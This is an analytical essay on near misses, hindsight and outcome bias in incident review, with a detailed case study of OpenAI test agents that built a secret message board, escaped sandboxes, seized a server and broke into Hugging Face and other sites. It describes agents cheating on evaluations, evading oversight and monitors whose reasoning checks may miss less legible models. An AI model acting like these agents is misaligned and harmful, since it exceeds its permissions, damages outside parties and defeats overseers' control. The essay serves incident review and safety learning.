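The rate of crossings is uncertain too, because three in ten weeks could come from a true rate of anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.9 a week. Even with a well-tested safeguard, the figure of 0.03 could therefore be several times too high or too low. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard works as well against the next model as against this one. A more capable model may both cross the boundary more often and get past the safeguard more easily, in which case the figure would rise by the product of the two increases.

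Each near miss is also some evidence that the safeguard works. Suppose the lab had not tested the safeguard, and its engineers thought the failure rate was equally likely to be 10 percent or 50 percent. On average, they would expect it to fail 30 percent of the time. After it holds three times, the higher rate becomes less likely, and the average falls to about 16 percent.

Whether the overall risk estimate should rise or fall depends on how many crossings the lab expected. If it had expected one in ten weeks, its estimate before the events was 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03 harmful events a week. Taking the three crossings at face value raises that to 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.05, so the near misses are a warning. If the lab had expected three crossings, its estimate falls from 0.09 to about 0.05, and it has good reason to feel somewhat safer. People who feel safer after a near miss can be right, but they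 usually notice that the safeguard held without asking why it was needed.

### When a near miss shows that the defenses work

Some people object that safety researchers are too quick to see every near miss as an alarm. Labs build safeguards to stop things, and a firewall that blocks a connection has done its job. Investors seem to agree. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) cites a finding that investors valued companies more highly after a ransomware attack that nearly succeeded than when there had been no attack. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because outsiders learn something about a company's defenses when they hold.

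People can also take only so many warnings seriously. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of hospital staff, quotes a nurse who picked up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, noticed at once and put it back. Officially, this was a near miss and required a report, but she said "we would drown in paperwork if we did that". If a lab had 100 near misses a week and spent as long on each as hospitals spend on an investigation, 20 to 90 hours, it would need between 50 and 225 full-time investigators.

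But this is a reason not to investigate every near miss, rather than a reason not to record them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that AI developers set a "deliberately low" threshold for reporting misbehavior during internal use, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for reporting channels that take little effort to use. Software can log a blocked connection with almost no effort. Without the log, the lab would not have known about the three crossings and could not have made the estimate above. Because people's attention is scarce, a lab should record nearly everything and choose carefully what to investigate.

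To decide whether a near miss is a warning or a success, a lab has to work out whether its defenses worked or it was lucky. Official definitions do not help much. Van Steen and colleagues note that EU cybersecurity law counts an event as a near miss whether someone prevented the harm or it simply did not materialize. They propose sorting near misses by whether a person or a system stopped the attack, and whether they did so by acting or by not acting. This helps in deciding who should learn from the event, but it does not separate skill from luck. In 2016, thieves tried to steal nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh's central bank, and an employee at Deutsche Bank noticed that a payment instruction said "fandation" instead of "foundation". The employee's question helped stop some $850 million in further losses. The proposed scheme would class this as a person acting to prevent harm. The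 employee deserves credit, but the central bank avoided those further losses only because the thieves made a spelling mistake.

A better test is whether the lab could rely on the same thing to stop the event next time. It could rely on a firewall whose failure rate someone had measured, but not on an expired password or an engineer who happened to be looking at the right screen. The number of defenses left also matters. If the first of four independent barriers stops an agent, the lab has learned that the barrier works, but if the fourth does, the lab needs to find out why the other three failed.

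People can easily skew these judgments once everyone knows that nothing bad happened. Engineers could therefore write down before each run what they expect the agent to attempt, how often, and which barrier should stop it. If the expected barrier stops the attempts, and they occur about as often as predicted, the lab can log them without further work. The lab should investigate if a later barrier stopped the agent, if nothing the lab had designed stopped it, or if the attempts came more often than predicted. In the invented case, no engineer would have listed an expired password as the barrier protecting the hospital's records, so the failed login would go straight to a reviewer.

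The lab should also investigate a few randomly chosen routine cases. An engineer can write predictions so vague that no result counts as a surprise, and a barrier can appear to hold when the agent has just stopped trying to get past it.

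## Whether reviewers can judge a decision once they know the outcome

Reviewers almost always know how an event ended before they judge the decisions that led to it. Psychologists have studied the effect of this knowledge by giving groups of people the same facts with different endings. Hindsight bias distorts people's sense of how likely the ending was. Outcome bias lowers their opinion of a decision that ended badly, even when they know the exact odds.

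### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of these groups read something false.

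Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, on average, while students who had read that the British won gave them 57 percent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people rated an ending as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after some bad defeats. This fact seemed more important to students who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, an alert that seemed unimportant on the day can look like an obvious warning a week later.

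Telling students to ignore the ending hardly helped. The average increase was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know it. A reviewer who asks what an engineer should have expected has much the same task.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not. After a model escapes its sandbox, an engineer may sincerely but wrongly remember that the sandbox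 always looked risky.

The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who do not. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. That converts to a *d* of about 0.35, close to the later result. Both analyses found larger effects for trivia questions than for other material, so the effect in reviews of real events may be below the average.

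Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from FORRT, an open-science group that tracks replications, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Hindsight bias is therefore a reason to check reviewers' judgments, but it doesn't justify dismissing everyone who says a problem was foreseeable.

Hindsight bias also affects how people interpret research results. In a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, people who had learned the result of an experiment were more confident that it would come out the same way again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants and an effect size of 0.40. After one failed training run, researchers may be too sure that the method would fail again.

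### Judging the same decision after success and failure

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether outcomes affect people's opinion of a decision even when hindsight cannot change the odds. They gave 20 students a list of medical decisions with the probabilities stated. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

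The decision to operate was reasonable, because the man could expect about 13.8 more years with the operation (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The second rating is close to judging the two choices equally good. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

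Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect their ratings, and seven said they should not. Those seven still gave higher ratings after successes. Four students thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had been harsher after failures.

Baron and Hershey tested only 20 students, so the size of the effect was very uncertain. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants gave the physician's decision an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, an effect of *d* = 1.10. This is much larger than the average effect for hindsight bias, though it comes from a single scenario. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Neither experiment included a group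 that did not know the outcome, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from excessive blame after failure and how much from excessive praise after success.

Professional reviewers make the same error. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which patients had been injured under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

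Some of the shift could be sensible, because the anesthesiologists may have suspected that a permanent injury meant the summary had left something out. But the same slip can cause a temporary or a permanent injury, so a shift of about 30 points is hard to justify. A lab should expect a similar shift from its own senior engineers when they review an agent's escape.

### Wrong lessons after bad luck and good luck

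When a sound decision ends badly, reviewers may condemn it and the organization may stop making decisions like it. If sound research bets succeed one time in five, a lab that treats every failed bet as poor judgment will punish four out of five people who choose correctly, and others will learn to propose safer and less valuable projects. Roese and Vohs (2012) warn in *Hindsight Bias* that company managers may likewise avoid new initiatives because they expect blame for problems nobody could have foreseen.

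Organizations may also abandon a sound method after one bad result. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study which found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it.

Good luck makes a reckless decision look better than it was. Baron and Hershey describe a 1981 experiment in which nurses read about a colleague's poor work, such as leaving a bed rail down. The nurses' judgments of her responsibility depended on whether the patient had fallen out of bed, even though leaving the rail down was equally careless either way. The NASA staff who rated the fictional project manager highly after a lucky escape made a similar mistake.

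Outcome bias can even lead people to trust the worse decision-maker. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a fictional student chose which of two decks to draw a card from, and a red card won $20 for both the student and the participant. Half the cards in one deck were red, but nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards than the ordinary one, but a poor choice after a red card, which suggested that it had more. Yet when the student switched after a red card and won again, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

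People also judge a decision by how the rejected option would have turned out. In a set of gambles, participants thought better of someone who took a sure $200 when the alternative would have paid nothing than when it would have paid $300. A lab that turned down a research direction may judge that decision too harshly if a rival makes the direction work.

### Why a tidy explanation ends an inquiry too early

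After an event, people connect its outcome to what they already knew, and the facts that fit become easier to remember. Roese and Vohs report that the better the resulting story, the stronger the hindsight bias. People then tend to stop looking once they find a plausible cause, often something a person did. Even a surprising outcome can seem inevitable once somebody finds a neat explanation for it.

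Roese and Vohs relate the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument about why this happens. When people think about the future, they can see that many causes might combine to produce many different results. When they look back, they start from the one result that occurred and trace it to a few causes, or only one. They lose sight of the role of chance and the other ways things could have gone.

Their own example shows how easily this happens. They attribute the Concorde crash near Paris in 2000 to an engine sucking in a piece of metal from the runway. The French investigators described a longer chain, in which the metal cut a tire, a large piece of the tire struck the wing, and fuel poured from a ruptured tank and caught fire. Both accounts give a reason to keep runways cleaner, but only the longer one gives a reason for stronger tires and protective linings for the fuel tanks, which Concorde got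 before it carried passengers again.

Reviewers can test a tidy explanation of a failure by looking for the same cause in events that ended well. Suppose they conclude that an agent escaped because the team was in a hurry and skipped a check. If 50 other teams skipped the same check that month and nothing happened, the explanation is incomplete. The lab may still need to address the skipped check, but the reviewers also have to find out what was different about this run.

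### Warnings and alternative explanations

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it does not seem to work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. A forum post titled *Hindsight bias* describes an example in which mock jurors considered whether a city should have paid for precautions against a flood. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 24 percent thought the precautions necessary. Among those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57 percent found the city negligent. A third group got the same information as the second and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 percent of them found the city negligent.

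Asking people to explain how the outcome could have been different has better support. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several possible diagnoses, and learned which one was correct. Those who also had to explain why each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

Roese and Vohs call this approach consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Both conclusions can be right, because their meta-analysis combined different remedies and compared studies that differed in many other ways. The approach is worth trying because it takes only a few minutes, but a lab should not assume that it has removed the bias.

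Postmortems often contain sentences such as "if we had checked the network settings, the agent would not have escaped". Roese and Vohs report that imagining an alternative in this way can strengthen hindsight bias, because it supplies a satisfying cause for the outcome. Reviewers would do better to ask how the same decision could have ended well, or how the agent could have escaped even with the right settings.

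Asking for too many alternatives may also backfire. In several experiments, people who had to list ten ways things could have turned out differently, unlike those who listed two, found this hard and took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely. Most of these results come from one group of researchers, so the advice to stop at two or three is tentative.

### Hiding the outcome and rebuilding the timeline

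Keeping the outcome from reviewers may be easier than correcting for its influence. PSNet recommends that an independent panel review diagnostic mistakes without knowing how the patient fared, because radiologists read the same chest X-ray differently when they know the outcome. This remedy is untested, but the logic is strong, since Caplan's anesthesiologists could not have reacted to the severity of an injury they did not know about.

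Even if reviewers aren't told the outcome, they can guess it, because people usually hold a review after something has gone wrong. A lab could make this harder by mixing in cases that ended normally. Suppose it wants to know whether a team was careless to launch a test from which an agent escaped. It could give engineers from another department the launch plans for that test and nine that ended normally, with nothing dated after the launch. If they rate the team's plan as no worse than the rest, the team probably made an ordinary decision, and the lab's other launches may carry the same risk.

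Hiding the outcome from reviewers works only for judging the decision. Other people still need to know the outcome to find out what the agent did and repair the damage. The method also fails if everyone at the lab has already heard about the escape, so a small lab may need outside reviewers.

When the outcome can't be hidden from reviewers, they can reconstruct what people knew hour by hour. Fischhoff wrote in a 2025 review only that helping people to recover past perspectives "might help", so this remedy is supported more by reasoning than by evidence. He suggested in 1975 that working backward from an outcome hides the ways events could have gone differently, much as solving a maze backward hides its wrong turns. A timeline that starts before the event and moves forward should make those alternatives visible again.

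Reviewers can easily bring hindsight into the timeline by including only the facts that turned out to matter. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor and observed that signals become clear only after the disaster they pointed to. The signals OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion may also look clearer now than they did at the time. A fair timeline of a sandbox escape would therefore show all the alerts an engineer received that day, because missing one alert among 300 is easier to excuse than missing one of three.

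The timeline should rely on logs, messages and documents from the time wherever possible, because people interviewed after the outcome may misremember what they had expected, as the students did with their Nixon forecasts. Software records are especially useful because they show when each alert arrived and whether anyone opened it.

### Writing forecasts down beforehand

Written forecasts can help a lab decide which near misses to investigate, and they also let reviewers check what people remember expecting. If an engineer writes before a run that the agent has a 2 percent chance of reaching the internet, reviewers can correct anyone who later remembers the estimate as 20 percent. Correcting such errors matters because, as Fischhoff argued, people who underestimate how much the past surprised them see little reason to change their beliefs.

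Forecasters should record their reasons as well as their probabilities. Two engineers may both estimate a 2 percent chance that an agent will escape during a run, one because she tested the firewall and the other because no agent had escaped before. If the agent does escape, reviewers need those reasons to tell which engineer made a mistake. A single escape is weak evidence that 2 percent was a bad estimate, since events with that probability should happen about once in 50 runs. A lab can judge the probabilities better by scoring many forecasts together.

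People can only forecast outcomes they think of, and the premortem is meant to help them think of more. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has failed, and each writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the exercise in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. He wrote that imagining that an event has already happened increases people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 percent.

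Klein took the 30 percent figure from *Back to the future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who asked people to explain events and counted their reasons. People gave more reasons when they treated an event as certain to have happened than when they treated it as a possibility. The figure refers to the number of reasons. The experiment did not test whether the reasons were correct, or whether a team that held a premortem would be less likely to fail.

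In a premortem, people explain a failure as if they knew it had occurred. This may help a team list dangers, and it gives people with doubts an easy way to raise them. But explaining an outcome this way is also how hindsight bias arises, and a vivid story about a failure can make that failure seem more likely than it is. The team should therefore use the premortem to decide what to forecast, and estimate the probabilities separately.

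### How much weight one result deserves

Some people object that ignoring outcomes is also an error, because careless people have more accidents. Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes can be informative when a reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. The students in their study had all the relevant facts, so the outcome should have made no difference to them, but real reviewers seldom know that much.

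How much reviewers can learn about a decision from its outcome depends on how much more often that outcome follows careless decisions than careful ones. Suppose a lab believes, before looking at results, that 20 percent of its decisions are careless. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to two invented cases.

| | Research bet | Test of a risky agent |
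|---|---|---|
| Bad result after a careful decision | 80% | 0.1% |
| Bad result after a careless decision | 95% | 2% |
| Chance the decision was careless, given a bad result | 23% | 83% |
| Chance the decision was careless, given a good result | 6% | 20% |

A failed research bet barely changes the lab's opinion of whether the decision was careful, because most careful bets fail too. A success is better evidence of care, since careless bets seldom succeed in this example. In the risky test, an escape is a strong reason to suspect carelessness, but a harmless run leaves the estimated chance of carelessness at almost exactly 20 percent, because careless tests also nearly always end harmlessly.

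Even the 83 percent is only a reason to look closely, because about one escape in six would still follow a careful decision. Once reviewers have read the logs and the launch plan, they have direct evidence of how careful the team was, and the outcome should add little. Reviewers could record a rating of the decision before learning the outcome and explain any later change. If they lower the rating, they should be able to name a fact about the decision that the outcome helped them find.

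Roese and Vohs distinguish judging a past decision from choosing what to do next. A physician treating a patient today should use everything the latest X-ray shows, but it is unfair to expect an earlier physician to have known what only that X-ray revealed. Likewise, a lab can conclude that a team had good reasons to trust a sandbox and still not let anyone use it again until the hole the agent found is closed.

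## The warnings OpenAI had before the Hugging Face intrusion

In early July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents in one of its tests had taken over an internal server. Staff repaired the server, closed the hole the agents had used and restarted the tests. Within about a day the agents had found another way onto the internet, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been receiving warnings since late May, so the case shows in unusual detail how a company can fail to learn from near misses.

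Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report, published on August 26, and a shorter companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### What staff saw and decided

The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Many could reach one server running Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages from outside for them. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began using the server as a message board. By May 26, some agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

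Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any response by the team.

On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They found its agents using the server to post messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

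Late on July 4, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated on July 5 and discovered that the agents had held administrator control since June 26, the day before the scan. Over two days, staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. The security tests resumed on July 7.

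The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI did not notice it. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected. OpenAI staff stopped the runs only after a new alert on July 19. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realized it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already canceled the credentials because of the break-in.

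### Where the process broke down

| Signal | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: message board and forbidden internet access | A team noticed | Reporting: the leaders who handled the July response did not know |
| June 27: network scan | The monitor raised an alert, and responders found the source | Choosing a change: the run continued, and news of the board did not reach those leaders |
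| July 5: administrator control of the server | Staff took the server down and repaired it quickly | Scope of the fix: the repair closed one route and left the agents' behavior alone |
| July 7 to 13: second escape and intrusion | Nothing | Checking the fix, then noticing that it had failed |

OpenAI's staff noticed all three signals that came before the restart, but the process failed at later steps, as critics of hospital reviews would expect. Some people at OpenAI knew about the message board six weeks before the intrusion, but the people deciding how to respond in July did not. This looks like the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe.

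Unclear authority may also have contributed on June 27. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, and it has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run. That suggests the rules were vague, though OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff could have ordered a stop.

The repair in July was quick but narrow. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes a complaint that the security team knew agents were exploiting the server but did not add enough monitoring. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 ran on a model it had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. Staff had in effect removed one tool from a model that had learned to look for such tools.

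One more sign came on July 6, before the restart. Soon after staff had rebuilt the server, someone or something tried three times to reach outside addresses through it and failed. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed the attempts. Anyone who did could have taken them as proof that the repair had worked, or as a sign that agents were still trying to get out. An agent did get out just after midnight UTC on July 8.

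Staff also discovered the takeover partly by luck, because the agents crashed the server, which a lab can't count on happening. If the agents had used the server a little less, it might have stayed up, and they might have kept administrator control for much longer than nine days.

### What a reasonable responder knew

Several facts would have made these warnings seem less alarming at the time than they do in hindsight.

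In ExploitGym, agents attack software, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. A network scan during such a test could easily look like an agent doing its job. The agents left the first notes on the server using credentials OpenAI had given them, so they didn't have to break in. OpenAI also trains some agents to work together through an official collaboration tool, so messages between agents were not strange in themselves. The intrusion was also, according to OpenAI, the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization.

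The July responders have a good defense too. They did what a competent security team does with a hacked server, and they reported the flaw to the software's maker within a day. The agents escaped the second time through a different flaw, which nobody could have patched because nobody knew about it. But the responders could have cut off the server's internet access until they understood what the agents had been doing.

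The June 27 decision is harder to defend. A scan might be innocent, but the responders investigated further and found that agents who were supposed to work alone were coordinating and moving through the network. They could have justified a pause without thinking an escape was likely. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Suppose stopping one test for a day had been as harmful to OpenAI as losing a day of that training, which is surely an overestimate. Even without counting the damage to Hugging Face, a day's stop would have been worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-14 chance, or about 7 percent, of preventing the intrusion.

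The responders could not have known these costs exactly. Whether the chance of serious trouble was above 7 percent depends on how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published. Letting the run continue was a defensible risk if one in 50 such alerts led to serious trouble, but a bad decision even by the standards of the time if one in five did.

### What OpenAI has left out

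OpenAI also has not published the on-call staff's reasons. The staff may have felt safe because nothing bad had happened yet, like the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments who drove the Mars rover into the storm. Or they may have thought that scanning was part of the test. A lab could correct the second error by listing what agents may do in each test, but the list would not help much with the first.

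OpenAI also does not say whom the late-May team told, who approved the restart on July 7, or what that person checked first. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the instructions researchers gave the agents are also missing. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how clearly, if at all, the researchers told the agents to stay inside the test.

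OpenAI's accounts differ in places. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the companion post that they "should" have. A more important difference concerns the first message board. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), based on a talk that OpenAI executives gave at a security conference in early August, reported that the company had discovered the messages and shut them down in early July. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that clearing the board had been a side effect of rebuilding the server. Either staff tried to stop the messages and failed to check that the fix had worked, or the failure came earlier, when news of the messages did not reach them.

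### How strong the promised changes are

OpenAI has promised a long list of changes. The table grades five of them on the scale that hospitals use for corrective actions.

| Promised change | Strength | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the network so that high-risk runs cannot reach the internet, even through another system | Strong | The escape itself |
| Use monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions and page staff | Medium | Noticing |
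| Pause a run if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Medium | Deciding to stop |
| Specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Weak | Authority |
| List the behaviors that staff must escalate, by severity | Weak | Reporting |

The network redesign is the strongest fix because it works even if everyone ignores the alerts. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from these sandboxes and is putting two separate layers of network controls around risky runs. But OpenAI had tested and trusted the old sandbox too, and agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. The second layer will help only if agents can't get past it the same way they get past the first.

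The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced before the Challenger launch, because staff have to show that carrying on is safe. The rule could have made a difference on July 19, when the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, starting at 14:43, and took control of the machine underneath their sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that the secrets included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Even if the alert had taken half an hour to reach someone and the decision had taken another half hour, a pause at 13:03 would have come before the agents read any of the secrets.

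But the rule has a loophole: it applies only to the most severe alerts, and staff can carry on if they decide that an alert is a false positive. Someone who thinks a hacking test will always involve some scanning could dismiss an alert for that reason, and the June 27 run would have continued. OpenAI can close this loophole by defining severity well. Its planned list of triggers includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, and the responders had evidence of both on June 27.

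The two weakest changes on the scale directly address the failures of May and June, so they may still be the right ones. OpenAI could strengthen them through software. For example, the launch program could refuse to restart a suspended test until a named person had approved the restart and answered a few questions about what the agents had done. OpenAI is also building a system that would automatically end a test if the people it paged did not respond, which would count as a strong change once it worked.

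Another remedy, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, has better evidence than any of the five. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that this setup could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It would be an easy way to make many internal tests safer, but it is less useful when researchers need to know what a model can do without those restraints. A model might also behave differently in other tests.

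OpenAI is also trying to reduce the agents' motive to cheat. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping. Until that works, a lab could limit how long agents spend on tasks that no model has solved, since agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

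### Whether the new monitoring would have caught the agents

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It claims its current system would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible because the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning and regained internet access about 76 hours before they first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's servers. A monitor that caught the first connection would have given more than three days' warning. OpenAI does not say which event would have triggered the page, so "more than a day" may be a cautious figure or may mean that the monitor would have missed the first signs.

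But this is an easy test for the monitor. OpenAI writes that, while investigating, it improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behavior seen in this incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the case it was built to catch, and the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would do with a new kind of misbehavior.

OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate, and nobody can judge a monitor without one. Suppose a lab runs a million agent sessions a week and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a week and spend 50 hours reviewing them at 30 minutes each, which a large lab could manage. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 100, there would be 10,000 false alarms a week, which would take 5,000 hours to review. Staff would soon start dismissing alarms without looking closely.

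Newer models may be harder to monitor in this way. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its next model, Astra, it found that the model's reasoning could reveal substantially less about possible misbehavior than before. A monitor that would have caught a plan in July could miss the same plan in a model that writes less of it down.

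An alert also does not stop a run by itself. OpenAI received a real alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and its staff investigated and found the message board. Another alert on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently, so the 30-minute rule probably matters more than the extra warning time.

OpenAI could test its claim properly by freezing the monitor and running it on incidents that weren't used to design it, mixed with a large sample of ordinary sessions. It could then publish how many incidents the monitor caught and how often it raised false alarms.

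### What has come out since August

The August report covered only part of what OpenAI's agents had done. On September 4, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed that months earlier, agents had used a public, largely dormant German wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000.

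If OpenAI knew about the wiki before July, it had another strong warning, but the evidence that it knew is mixed. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, which could mean that they found out only after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki, and it denies that its lawyers pressed staff to keep quiet. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company knew before the intrusion, partly because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses came to the wiki just before the agents' activity ended. These visits are suggestive, but the addresses do not identify the visitors or show that anyone told the people running ExploitGym.

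In another case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website on June 18 that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached files that were not public, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. This was nine days before the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. The staff could not have known about the intrusion, which OpenAI discovered only in mid-August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company found it while reviewing earlier training and testing because of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a public inbox, and has since said that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

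This search through old records is some of the best evidence that OpenAI learned from the incident. Few of the hospitals discussed earlier looked for other cases of the same problem, but OpenAI did, and it found a serious one. It was much slower to tell the people affected.

On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how OpenAI will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. The company also published reports on six more cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a process for reporting safety issues inside the company. This process responds directly to what went wrong in late May. Its success will depend on whether staff use it to report odd behavior that has not yet hurt anyone.

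Outsiders have also kept finding problems. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own investigation and reported that OpenAI agents had tried without authorization to edit pages and to reach other websites through a public note-taking tool (Greig, 2026).

In August OpenAI also said it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the early signals. It does not seem to have published the results by early December, and there is no public evidence that the late-May team took its concerns to senior leaders. More may come out through the courts or state governments. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion, and other states have asked it to preserve its internal documents.

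## Whether removing blame leads to more learning

Only the staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 can fully explain why they did so. They are less likely to give a frank account if it could get them fired or be used in a lawsuit. Many software companies therefore hold blameless postmortems, in which nobody is punished for what they admit. Some safety experts reply that an organization must still punish certain kinds of conduct.

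There is fairly good evidence that people report more when they are protected from punishment, but only weak evidence that accidents then fall. Supporters of removing blame often treat evidence of more reports as evidence that it also improves analysis and reduces accidents.

### The argument for blameless reviews

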